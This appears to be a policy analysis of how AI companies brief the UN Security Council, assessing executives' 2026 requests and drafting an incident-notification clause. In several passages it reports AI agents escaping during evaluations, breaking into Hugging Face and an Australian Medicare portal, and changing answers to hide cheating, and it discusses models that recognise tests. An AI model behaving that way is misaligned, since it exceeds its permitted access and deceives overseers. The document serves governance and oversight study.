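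Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, criticized the concept note for seeking an international system of AI governance that would exempt some industries or states. He did not criticize the briefers. Blinken said that the Council should help to "set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI". This was a strong statement for a permanent member, and the United States held that position until about the end of the Biden administration.

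### September 2025: South Korea invites no company

South Korea had been building a reputation in AI diplomacy. Its concept note mentions that it had hosted the Seoul summit, co-hosted a summit on military AI and co-written a General Assembly resolution on military AI. Lee Jae Myung chaired the September 2025 meeting, becoming the first Korean president to preside over an open debate of the Council. He also used the meeting to talk about the Asia-Pacific summit his country was about to host, according to Asia Business Daily's *First Korean President to Preside Over Security Council Open Debate*.

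The invited experts were Yoshua Bengio, who spoke by video, and Yejin Choi, a Stanford computer scientist who grew up in South Korea. The concept note does not explain why no company executive was among them.

Bengio said that AI could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks in as little as five years, or perhaps ten, and that scientists still did not know how to make it reliably safe. His requests, according to the United Nations' machine-made transcript, were more specific than those at the earlier meetings. He wanted much more research on safe AI, technology to check that countries keep their agreements, international red lines against unacceptable risks, and substantial government visibility into what developers do. Choi asked for funding for high-risk science, shared public data and computing, and training for researchers in countries that lack them. She also wanted AI that needs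 less data and computing power, so that more countries could build it.

This was an open debate, so states outside the Council could speak. Speakers repeatedly mentioned companies, but no one was there to respond on their behalf. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, called for a global framework to limit the harm from a few countries and private companies holding so much power, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism".

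The American position had reversed in nine months. The Trump administration's representative said, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", and counted "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that he said endanger progress. China wanted a consensus on global governance. According to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the other members were still divided, as they had been since 2023. Some wanted the Council to keep up with the technology, while others preferred the General Assembly and specialised forums.

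| Meeting | Convened by | Invited experts | What they asked for | Outcome document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Britain, with a safety summit to promote | Jack Clark (Anthropic), Yi Zeng (Chinese Academy of Sciences) | Clark: government investment in testing. Zeng: a Council working group | None |
| December 2024 | United States, in the Biden administration's last weeks | Yann LeCun (Meta), Fei-Fei Li (Stanford) | LeCun: a shared open model, and rules that do not hinder open-source AI. Li: public investment and a research institute | None |
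| September 2025 | South Korea, with its president in the chair | Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal and LawZero), Yejin Choi (Stanford) | Bengio: safety research, verification, red lines. Choi: public computing and data, training | None |

Most of these requests matched the speaker's own work. LeCun's company released open models. Li and Choi, both academics, asked for public research funding. Bengio told the Council about LawZero, his nonprofit for safe AI, and said the world needed many more such projects. The requests may still be good, but the presiding government picks the speakers and so decides much of what the Council will hear.

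### How the opportunity goes to waste

General topics appeal to a presidency because every member can accept them and has something to say about them. Polyanskiy complained in 2023 that the British note listed a disparate set of trends that would fit any subject, and he had a point. South Korea's guiding questions two years later covered peacekeeping, international law, the most urgent risks and the UN's other AI initiatives, so almost any statement would have been relevant. A company could suggest a narrower topic to the presidency, such as how governments should tell each other about an AI system that has escaped its developer's control, and present an incident of its own as an example.

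Presidencies also like famous speakers, who attract ministers and journalists. LeCun and Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, gave the Council opposite views on whether people can keep advanced AI under control. A delegate could not have chosen between them on reputation. Test results might have helped, but neither company speaker brought any. Clark argued for testing but did not describe any tests that Anthropic had run. An engineer who runs such tests would attract a smaller audience but could give it new information.

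The worst mistake is to speak when no government plans to follow up. Neither the British nor the South Korean concept note mentions a text for the Council to adopt. Switzerland, by contrast, drafted the October 2024 presidential statement on science, the only outcome text in Security Council Report's August 2025 list of Council documents on AI. The Council adopted the statement on the same day that Switzerland held a briefing on scientific developments, so the negotiations must have taken place beforehand.

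Timing also matters because governments and Council members change. Five of the ten elected members left the Council twelve days after the American meeting in December 2024, and Blinken left office about a month after it. South Korea had three months left in its term when it held its debate. Britain has a permanent seat and did follow up, but at its own summit outside the UN. France, which convened the September 2026 meeting, also has a permanent seat. Before accepting an invitation, a company can ask the presiding government which country will draft a text and whether that country will still be on the Council when members negotiate it.

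## Deciding what to ask for: the September 2026 briefing

France's meeting on 23 September 2026 gave companies a better opportunity than the previous three because its subject was narrower. Security Council Report, which Stanciuc cites, called it the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Three chief executives made about ten requests between them. Few were ready for a government to act on, mostly for reasons a company can work out before it speaks.

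### The meeting

France held the meeting during the General Assembly's high-level week, when many foreign ministers are already in New York, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. The day before, a French official said Yoshua Bengio would speak first, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). Altman came to the chamber. Amodei and Delangue spoke by video, and Borenstein and Peltz noted that Delangue's connection was glitchy.

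DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese developers, were reportedly invited too, but neither spoke. The French official did not list them, and 尚 and 谭 named only the same four guests in their report from the meeting. It is unclear why they stayed away. Their absence mattered because several requests were for common tests and reporting, and nobody there could say whether a Chinese developer would agree to them.

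On 22 September, before the briefing, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). His officials were also discussing with China how to notify each other of AI incidents, so he didn't oppose all cooperation. But Altman and Amodei could expect an American veto of anything that looked like a new global regulator.

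### Four questions to put to a request

A company can test a request before the meeting by trying to answer four questions about it.

1. Who must act? A request aimed at companies usually needs governments to pass it on through national law. If the company could do the thing itself tomorrow, delegates will wonder why it is asking them.
2. What must they do? An official who hears the request should be able to tell whether their country already does it.
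3. How would anyone check? Verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping its commitments, is easy for some duties and nearly impossible for others.
4. Could this Council decide it? Even where the Council has the legal power to act, one of the present permanent members may be sure to veto the request.

Barrot compared AI with the dawn of the atomic age, and nuclear safety has an agreement that answers most of these questions well. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. Even if a private company runs the plant, the state where the accident happens must promptly warn any country that the radiation could affect and tell it the time, place and nature of the accident. Other countries can check to some extent, because instruments can detect radiation from far away. Swedish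 instruments detected the fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet government announced anything. Governments negotiated the convention at the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the Security Council had no part in writing it.

### Altman: standards, reports and channels

Altman made three requests, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The first was for common standards for frontier AI, including standards for measuring what systems can do and assessing their risks. The second was for fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying AI incidents. The third was for secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to share information about emerging vulnerabilities and threats.

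A standard for measuring capabilities would specify, for example, which tasks to set, which tools to allow and how many attempts to count when testing whether a model can break into a computer network. Each government could still decide for itself what score makes a model too dangerous to release, or set no limit at all. This makes measurement much easier to agree on than regulation, and a government that dislikes regulation might well accept such a standard. The Security Council lacks the expertise to write one, so at most it could encourage others to do so.

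Incident reports are hard to make both "accurate and speedy", in Altman's phrase, because in the first hours a company may not know what its agent did or whose systems it reached. California law gives developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, while New York law allows 72 hours. A request to governments needs to include deadlines like these, probably one for a short first notice and another for a full account.

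The request also needs to specify who receives the report. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A law that made OpenAI report to an American regulator would have helped Australia only if the regulator had passed the news on. So the company has to tell its own government, which is a matter for national law, and that government has to tell other governments, which an international agreement could help with.

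The secure channels are the easiest of Altman's requests to carry out, since states have already named contact points for serious cyber incidents in a UN directory. Deciding who gets access is harder. A warning about an unfixed software flaw is as useful to an intelligence service that wants to exploit the flaw as it is to defenders, so governments are unlikely to share such warnings with all 193 UN members. They might share them with a few allies and reserve a UN-wide channel for incidents that are over or have already spread across borders.

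Altman also set a condition for building new systems, in Xinhua's account: a company should first have strong evidence that it can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. Here the first question has an awkward answer, because it is OpenAI that must act, and it needs no permission from the Council. Altman more or less conceded this. Bengio had just told ambassadors that the companies were free to slow down, and Altman agreed that OpenAI was not locked in a race: "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past." (ABC News pointed out that both OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models within the past week, after calling on the industry to "pace the frontier".)

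If OpenAI decides for itself whether its evidence is strong enough, Altman's principle is a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law enforces. Governments could give that decision to a regulator, which would make the principle something close to a licence.

### Amodei: a narrow ban, verification and common tests

Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that all countries can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. This was the day's most promising idea for the Security Council, but it can mean two different things.

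It could mean that nobody may use AI to make a biological weapon, which is already the law almost everywhere. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its member states to develop such weapons, and Resolution 1540 covers terrorists and other non-state actors. Both apply with or without AI. A new ban would be easy to support because it would change so little. It might still be worth having as a first point of agreement between the United States and China, but a company that asks for it should know that it would achieve little else.

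Alternatively, the ban could require developers to stop their models from helping, which would be new for most countries. Developers might have to test models for dangerous biological knowledge before release, train them to refuse certain requests, watch for suspicious users, and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Each measure costs money, and governments would disagree about how much is enough.

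The line between permitted and forbidden help is also hard to draw. Amodei told the Council about a molecular machine that Anthropic had recently announced, which he said could be a new gene-editing mechanism with uses in gene therapy. A model that can make such a discovery may also be able to help someone design a pathogen. The wording would therefore have to cover particular kinds of help, such as help with making a known virus more transmissible, because a ban on all help with advanced biology would take away the benefits Amodei described.

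His second proposal was for evaluation and verification systems that let states assess what frontier AI can do and check that others are keeping their commitments. Assessing capabilities requires access to the model and enough time and computing power to test it properly. The evidence needed to check a commitment depends on what was promised. Company records may be enough to check a promise to test before release, but checking a limit on the size of training runs would require information about the company's data centres, which its government may consider a matter of national security.

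Placing outside evaluators inside companies would help with both jobs. They could examine unreleased models and see how staff already use them. The July incident supports this, because OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal evaluation, which no test of a public product would have covered. But how much this would reassure other governments depends on who employs the evaluators and whom they may tell. An evaluator whom the company pays and binds to secrecy would reassure them little. One who reports to a foreign government would reassure them more, but it's hard to imagine the US government letting Chinese inspectors into Anthropic, or the Chinese government letting Americans into DeepSeek. It would be more realistic for each country to evaluate its own developers with common methods and share some of the results. Governments would then have to trust each other's evaluators, which is easier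 than trusting each other's companies.

Amodei's third proposal combined common tests for loss of control and misuse with incident notification, which means telling governments or other parties about a serious AI failure or misuse within a set time. Loss of control is much harder to test for than misuse. In a misuse test, the evaluator checks whether a model can help a person do something harmful, such as attack a power grid, and can usually score the result. Testing for loss of control means finding out whether the model would escape or resist human oversight if it had the chance, and a model that recognises the test may behave well only until it ends. Bengio told the Council that over the summer agents had changed their answers to hide their cheating. Passing a loss-of-control test is therefore weaker evidence than failing one, and a common standard would have to allow for this. The standard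 would also need rules for containment, since both OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's models reached real outside systems during tests.

According to Xinhua's summary of the proposal, notification would apply to AI incidents "significant to global security". That threshold is the most important part of the request. OpenAI's agents broke into one company's systems in July, and officials could reasonably disagree about whether that would qualify. With a high threshold, a government might never have heard of that incident, which the Council spent much of the meeting discussing. A low threshold would produce many more reports, some trivial, and give companies more reason to resist it.

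### Delangue: openness

Delangue was the only executive there who could speak as the victim of an AI incident. He said the July attack showed a need for more transparency and stronger global standards on monitoring and disclosing incidents. His most specific suggestion was to require companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step logs of what an AI agent did.

This does well on the third question. After a break-in, the victim has its own logs, so investigators can compare them with the developer's trace and look for gaps. Hugging Face had already reconstructed the break-in from its side. A complete trace from OpenAI could also show what the agents were trying to do and whether they had tried other targets first. But traces can contain passwords, personal data and working methods of attack. Under a sensible rule, the developer would send the full trace to the victim and a regulator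 at once, and an edited version would be published after the operators of the affected systems had fixed the flaws. Delangue wanted the sharing to be mandatory, which would require a law in each developer's home country.

Delangue also made a broader case for open-source AI. He told the Council that the biggest risk is the "asymmetry of powerful AI". According to Xinhua, he meant that attackers could have it without defenders having it, and a handful of companies or countries could have it without the rest. More open-source tools would spread capabilities and control more widely. This argument is attractive to countries that host no frontier developer, probably more so than a warning about loss of control.

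It is hard to reconcile with Amodei's ban, though, because the developer of a downloadable model can't monitor how people use it, and users can often train away its refusals. Whether openness helps defenders more than attackers depends on the kind of attack. In software, defenders can use the same model to find a flaw and may be able to fix it within days. Nobody can protect a population against a new pathogen that quickly, so Delangue's argument is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. A delegate who wanted to support both men would have to treat cyberattacks and biological weapons differently.

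Delangue also warned against fear-based narratives and said that anthropomorphic language and science-fiction imagery should not drive decisions. Barrot, who was chairing, compared the present state of AI to HAL 9000, the runaway computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Governments can't vote on Delangue's advice, but it is useful to anyone drafting a briefing, because an account of which systems the agents entered, and how, gives officials something to regulate, and the image of a murderous computer usually doesn't.

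### Bengio's requests as a comparison

Bengio did not represent a company, so his list helps show what the executives included and left out. He described the threats of catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control. He asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared mechanism for reporting them, and international agreements to promote technical solutions that make AI safe by design. Stanciuc reported that he also called for licensing frontier AI. The Scientific Panel that he co-chairs is not allowed to prescribe policy, so these were presumably his own views.

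All four speakers wanted some form of incident reporting, even though they disagree about openness and about how frightened to be. That makes incident reporting the obvious subject for a first text. Bengio's version rightly starts with what counts as an incident, because governments can't pool reports until they agree on that.

Licensing is the main item on his list with no counterpart among the executives' reported requests. A developer would need permission to build or release a powerful system, and would normally have to satisfy an outside assessor that the system was safe. Altman and Amodei both said their companies would slow down when necessary, and under licensing a regulator could make them do so.

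But Bengio's independence does not make his proposal any more practical for this Council. Only national regulators could issue licences, and a resolution requiring them to would face the American objection. "Safe by design" is also too vague to check until somebody defines it, and defining it is partly a research problem. His requests are more demanding than the companies' and about as hard to turn into a draft resolution.

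The table applies the four questions to each request. Where a speaker left an answer open, the entry gives the most natural reading.

| Request | Who must act | What they must do | How to check | Could this Council decide it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards for capabilities and risks (Altman) | Standards bodies, then governments | Agree on methods and require developers to use them | Repeat the measurements | It could only encourage the work |
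| Incident reporting (Altman) and notification (Amodei) | Developers, then their governments | Report within a set time and warn other countries | Compare reports with victims' logs; incidents without victims are hard to find | It could ask states to do this; an order would probably meet a veto |
| Secure channels (Altman) | Governments, infrastructure operators, experts | Name contacts and share threats | Send test messages | Yes, as a request to states |
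| Ban on using AI for biological weapons (Amodei) | Governments, and developers under national law | Outlaw the use; possibly require safeguards in models | Review laws; test models | Partly, by building on Resolution 1540 |
| Verification of capabilities and commitments (Amodei) | Governments and developers | Give evaluators access to models and records | Place outside evaluators inside companies | Very unlikely |
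| Tests for loss of control and misuse (Amodei) | Evaluators and developers | Agree on tests and run them safely | Repeat them, allowing for models that recognise a test | It could only encourage the work |
| Sharing of agent traces (Delangue) | Developers, under national law | Hand over full logs after an incident | Compare them with the victim's logs | Very unlikely |
| More open-source AI (Delangue) | Developers, and governments that buy AI | Release or adopt open tools | Look at what is public | It could encourage this, but has no need to |
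| Incident definition and shared reporting (Bengio) | Governments | Agree on one definition and pool reports | See whether national reports use it | In theory; other bodies suit it better |
| Licensing (Bengio) | National regulators | Refuse permission for unsafe systems | Inspect developers and look for unlicensed training | No, given American opposition |
| Agreements on AI that is safe by design (Bengio) | Governments and researchers | Develop and promote safer designs | Unclear until "safe" has a definition | It could only encourage the work |

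### How governments replied

Britain responded most warmly to the companies. Ed Miliband said of the executives, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." He said governments must ensure that AI is safe and that AI companies are transparent, and must get better at guarding against accidents. He argued that the world can secure AI's benefits only once regulation is in place. This was close to what Altman and Amodei wanted, but Miliband meant to pursue global standards through the G20 rather than the Security Council, where Britain is a permanent member and can draft resolutions.

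Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to set up new global structures. He added that the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the technology's benefits. The executives did not ask for a pause in the chamber, but both had recently called for slower development, and Kratsios was partly answering that call. His reported remarks do not rule out common measurements, a ban on AI-made biological weapons, or contact points that need no new institution. This does not mean he supports them, but a company deciding what to ask for next could reasonably start with them.

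China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and cooperation, equal attention to development and security, and AI that benefits humanity. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summed up China's position as a call for shared global governance. This appears more favourable to the companies than the American reply, but it is much less specific. Press accounts do not report Fu taking a position on tests, traces or notification. No Chinese company attended the meeting either, so the Council learned little about what China would accept.

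Speaking for France, Barrot said AI's capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged states to write rules together within the UN, strengthen safeguards and oversight, and create a global mechanism for governing AI. This went further than the executives' requests, and Kratsios had ruled out a global mechanism. France would have had a better chance of American support if it had taken up one of the narrow requests and left the mechanism for later.

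Press accounts of the meeting mention no resolution or presidential statement, even in draft, so the Council appears to have adopted nothing. Two months later António Guterres was still calling for much the same things. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that on 24 November he told a Council debate on technology and conflict resolution that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He also wanted independent oversight and said that the companies that build the systems must be held accountable. But he named the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel, neither of which can bind anyone, as the means of building cooperation.

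### What the Council might have accepted

Two smaller requests would have had a better chance. First, the Council could have asked states to name a contact point for AI incidents that cross borders. It would have been clear who had to act, and anyone could have checked the list to see which states had done so. The United States was already discussing notification with China, and Russia, which wants national control over AI, would have kept that control. However, states would not have been obliged to use the contacts.

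The other request would build on Amodei's ban. The Council already has a committee that collects states' reports on Resolution 1540, with a mandate until 2032. The Council could ask it to examine whether national laws cover people who use AI to develop biological weapons, and what safeguards governments require of developers. Kratsios objected to creating a new institution, and this would not need one. It would also fit with Trump's statement to the General Assembly in September 2025 that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention using an AI verification system. Several governments disliked the Council making general law in 2004, and some members might still resist. But a request for information imposes less than the original resolution did.

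These are arguably very small requests for the heads of two of the most powerful AI companies to make of the Security Council. Ministers and journalists came to hear about dangers to humanity, and a speech about contact points might have wasted their attention. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told Borenstein and Peltz that the UN is not in the driver's seat on AI but "hasn't been kicked out of the car yet". On that view, keeping governments interested has some value in itself, and a narrow request could make the problem look smaller than it is.

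A briefer can both give a warning and make a request, though. Altman could have given the same warning and then used his last minute to make one request that the French mission had already shown to the other fourteen members. That would have required OpenAI to settle on the request by about August and someone to write it down.

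## Putting proposals in writing

Jack Clark's one request to the Security Council in 2023 was weaker in the official record than in his prepared text. A company can avoid this by giving delegates proposed wording. An official who likes an idea in a speech still has to put it into words, clear them with a ministry and defend them line by line. A company that supplies the wording saves the official some of this work and gains some influence over what the idea becomes. In 1988, for example, American, European and Japanese business groups published a full draft of rules on intellectual property, six years before governments signed the TRIPS agreement on the same subject.

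Written proposals are easier to compare. Two speakers can both call for "timely reporting" when one means three days and the other fifteen, and listeners may not notice the difference until the speakers write down the number. Outsiders can also hold authors to what they have written. If a company publishes the point at which it would stop developing a model, journalists can later ask whether it has reached that point.

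A submitted framework is a written proposal for rules, standards or institutions that a company gives to governments or an international body. Companies cannot circulate official UN documents, so they need a government to do it. A government can attach the text to a letter, as Britain did with its concept note, or rework it as a "non-paper", an unsigned draft that no delegation has to defend. The company gets no public credit for a non-paper, which may be an advantage if other governments distrust the company.

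### A design for an institution

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority for "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any that existed. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed and secured their models. Tracking computing power and energy use would help it find these projects. Companies would first adopt some of the rules voluntarily, and individual countries would follow. Models below the threshold would need no licences or audits.

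António Guterres soon supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment paper *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The paper predicted that several overlapping institutions would emerge instead of a single agency, and so far they have. The UN's advisory body also stopped short of recommending an agency.

OpenAI's proposal was a short blog post without enough detail to draft a treaty from. It gave no figure for the threshold and did not explain which states would found the agency, how it would vote, who would pay for it or what would happen to a country that refused to admit inspectors. The comparison with the IAEA also has a technical flaw, because nuclear inspectors can weigh and count uranium, but nobody has an equally good measure of how dangerous an AI system is. Computing power is a rough substitute, and California later used it to define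 a frontier model, with a threshold of 10^26 operations in training.

The vagueness had a benefit, because Guterres could welcome the idea without committing any government to anything. The post did well for its length at getting a subject discussed, but it gave negotiators almost no wording.

OpenAI's later proposals have mostly been smaller. Its *AI progress and recommendations*, published in November 2025, asked frontier developers to agree on shared safety principles and suggested that several countries' safety institutes coordinate on bioterrorism and self-improving AI. Altman returned to the IAEA comparison at the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, but his requests to the Security Council that September did not depend on a new agency. OpenAI appears never to have published a draft statute for such an agency.

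### Promises at a summit and in company policies

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a few more joined later. Each promised to publish, before the Paris summit in February 2025, a safety framework explaining how it would deal with severe risks from its most advanced models. The framework had to include thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it enough. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not reduce the risk enough.

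This wording is strong for a voluntary commitment, and anyone could check whether the signatories met the deadline. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in early 2025, so several signatories had evidently missed it. The companies also kept the most important decision for themselves, because each sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them.

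OpenAI's framework shows the difficulty. The company has pledged to pause development at the highest risk level, "critical", until it has better controls. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several outside experts thought the company might have reached that level, Nolan (2026) reported in the Fortune article *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI had not confirmed this when she wrote. The experts could at least make a specific accusation because OpenAI had published the level and what it would do on reaching it.

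California has since required large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). In the law's findings, legislators noted that such frameworks were already an industry practice among the major developers, but that not all of them reported enough. Companies can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to CalMatters (2025). They still choose their own thresholds, and they can weaken a framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. So a company that wants other governments to copy its framework should expect to be asked who sets the thresholds.

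### Reports on a common form

Safety frameworks are hard to compare because each company organises its own differently. In February 2025, the OECD tried to solve this by opening a reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. Companies answer the same questions in seven areas, including how they identify risks, secure their systems, handle incidents and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes their answers online.

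Twenty organisations reported in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies. In a September 2025 review of their answers, the OECD found that developers were using more sophisticated methods to assess and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and AI tools that help with the checks. Large technology companies generally had more advanced practices. Tools for marking AI-generated content, such as watermarks, were still uncommon outside the biggest firms.

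These findings describe what companies reported about themselves. The OECD does not audit the answers, and a company can write a good description of a process that its staff seldom follow. Reporting is also voluntary, so the developers with the weakest practices can choose not to take part. The form's main use is probably to show officials drafting laws what companies of different sizes already do. They can compare, for example, how OpenAI and a Japanese telecoms company answered the question on incidents. The form would be more useful if it asked for numbers, such as how many incidents a company had recorded and how long it took to tell the people affected.

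### Open letters

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools for deliberately slowing AI development across all the leading companies. They were particularly worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

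Nolan reported that more than 1,200 people had signed by the following day. She named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and several of the company's co-founders. She also named Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. She did not name Altman.

It is easy to misreport a signature from OpenAI's chief scientist on such a letter as support from OpenAI. Nolan described the signers as employees and did not report that any company had itself signed. Amodei's signature comes fairly close to a corporate position because, as chief executive, he can direct Anthropic's policy. Pachocki's signature is good evidence of what a senior scientist at OpenAI believes, but it does not bind the company.

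In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and hundreds of others signed a single sentence calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but it did not name who should act. The 2026 letter does, though it does not specify the tools. Experts told Nolan that the companies wanted a neutral party to verify that everyone was slowing down at once, since a company that slowed alone could lose ground to less cautious rivals. This might mean inspecting data centres or counting chips, and governments would disagree strongly about either. The vague wording made it possible for employees of rival companies to sign together, but a government that agreed with them would still have to do all the drafting.

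### What happened in Australia

Several speakers at the Security Council in September 2026 wanted incident notification, but none was reported to have proposed a text. An incident Australia was dealing with that month shows what such a text would have to contain.

In June 2026, OpenAI was using an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in California), the agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or other personal information.

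Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports, based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email was sent.

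The incident went unnoticed for 54 days, OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the agency, and the Australian government took nine days to tell its own senior officials. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) explains that OpenAI found the incident only because it was reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the break-in at Hugging Face. The company waited to tell the agency because it wanted to finish investigating and send a detailed account, but it later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

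Although the agent apparently did little damage, the delay mattered because Services Australia began repairing the weakness only in mid-September. For almost three months, anyone else who found it could have used it. On 23 September, thirteen days after his company's email, Altman asked the Security Council for fast and accurate incident reporting.

### A clause on incident notification

The following clause is written for a national law. For a non-binding text, such as an OECD recommendation, "shall" would become "should".

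1. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system, during development, testing or use, causes harm or acts outside the limits that its developer or user set for it.
2. A developer shall give notice of an incident if the AI system (a) entered another party's computer system without permission, by exploiting a flaw or using someone else's credentials; (b) contributed to a death, a serious injury or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or (c) deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this.
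3. The duty falls on the company that trained the model, whether or not it has released the model. It begins when the company knows, or has good reason to suspect, that such an incident has happened.
4. The developer shall notify the operator of the affected system, the developer's own government and the government of the country where the operator is based. Each government shall have a contact point that answers at all hours.
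5. The first notice is due within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if lives are in danger. A fuller report is due within 15 days, followed by updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is over. Developers shall check the logs of their own tests and internal use within 30 days of each run.
6. Recipients shall keep personal data, trade secrets and details of unrepaired flaws confidential. The affected country may publish the date and nature of the incident once the operator has repaired the flaw, or after 90 days at the latest.
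7. Developers shall keep the relevant logs for five years. Regulators in the developer's country may inspect them, and shall tell the affected country what they find.

Paragraph 1 includes near misses. The OECD would arguably class the Medicare case as only a "hazard", because the agent did no known harm to people or property. Paragraph 2 limits which incidents a company must report promptly. Its third item comes from California's SB 53, and its first fills that law's main gap. SB 53 applied to OpenAI, which the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) identified in January as the only publicly known large frontier developer. But the Medicare case does not appear to fit any of the law's four categories of critical safety incident. There was no injury or catastrophe, and no account of the case mentions the agent deceiving OpenAI to get around its controls.

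The words about flaws and credentials are meant to limit the number of reports. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, according to Information Age, and agents that browse the web must often try pages they can't access. If every failed attempt counted, regulators would receive far more reports than they could read. Some borderline cases would remain, such as an agent that uses a password it finds on a public page. The clause would cover that case, and some developers would object.

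Paragraph 3 covers unreleased models because the agent in the Medicare case was internal. This has some precedent in the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories promise to track and report serious incidents over a model's whole lifecycle.

Under SB 53, developers report to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office may pass a report on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but the law does not mention foreign governments. Paragraph 4 therefore requires the developer to tell the affected country directly. To keep notices from going unread, it also requires contact points to be available continuously, as the 1986 nuclear convention does.

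Confidentiality is harder to settle. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. This encourages companies to be frank, but other developers learn little from each case. The 90-day limit in paragraph 6 follows a common practice among security researchers, who often give a software maker that long to fix a flaw before publishing it. A government with thousands of old systems to repair may need longer.

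The checks in paragraph 7 are the weakest part. A regulator can inspect logs only if it suspects something, and Services Australia had not noticed the agent. California's law also protects employees who report dangers, and a company insider is probably the person most likely to reveal an incident that the company has kept quiet. Any country adopting the clause would benefit from copying that protection.

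### When notice would have been due

The table applies existing deadlines to the Medicare case, whether or not the case meets each rule's conditions. Each deadline runs from 12 August, the latest date OpenAI could have discovered the incident.

| Deadline | Where it comes from | Notice due | Days before OpenAI's email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | California, when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 13 August | 28 |
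| 2 days | EU code, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 14 August | 27 |
| 72 hours | New York's law, and the first notice in the clause above | 15 August | 26 |
| 5 days | EU code, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | 24 |
| 10 days | EU code, for a death | 22 August | 19 |
| 15 days | California, for other critical safety incidents; EU code, for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 27 August | 14 |

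The five-day deadline fits the case best, but it is unclear whether it applied. The law firm Latham & Watkins pointed out in *EU AI Act* that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. An internal model that entered an Australian system might also fall outside European law. If the deadline did apply, OpenAI would have owed its report to the AI Office in Brussels, with no duty to tell the Australian government. New York's law does not take effect until January 2027.

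Even the shortest deadline would have brought the notice forward by only four weeks, because every deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and almost two thirds of the delay came before that. Counting only from discovery also gives a company a reason not to look very hard for incidents. Paragraph 5 therefore requires developers to check their logs within 30 days. OpenAI would have had to check this run by 19 July and, if it had spotted the problem, send a first notice by 22 July, 50 days before it did.

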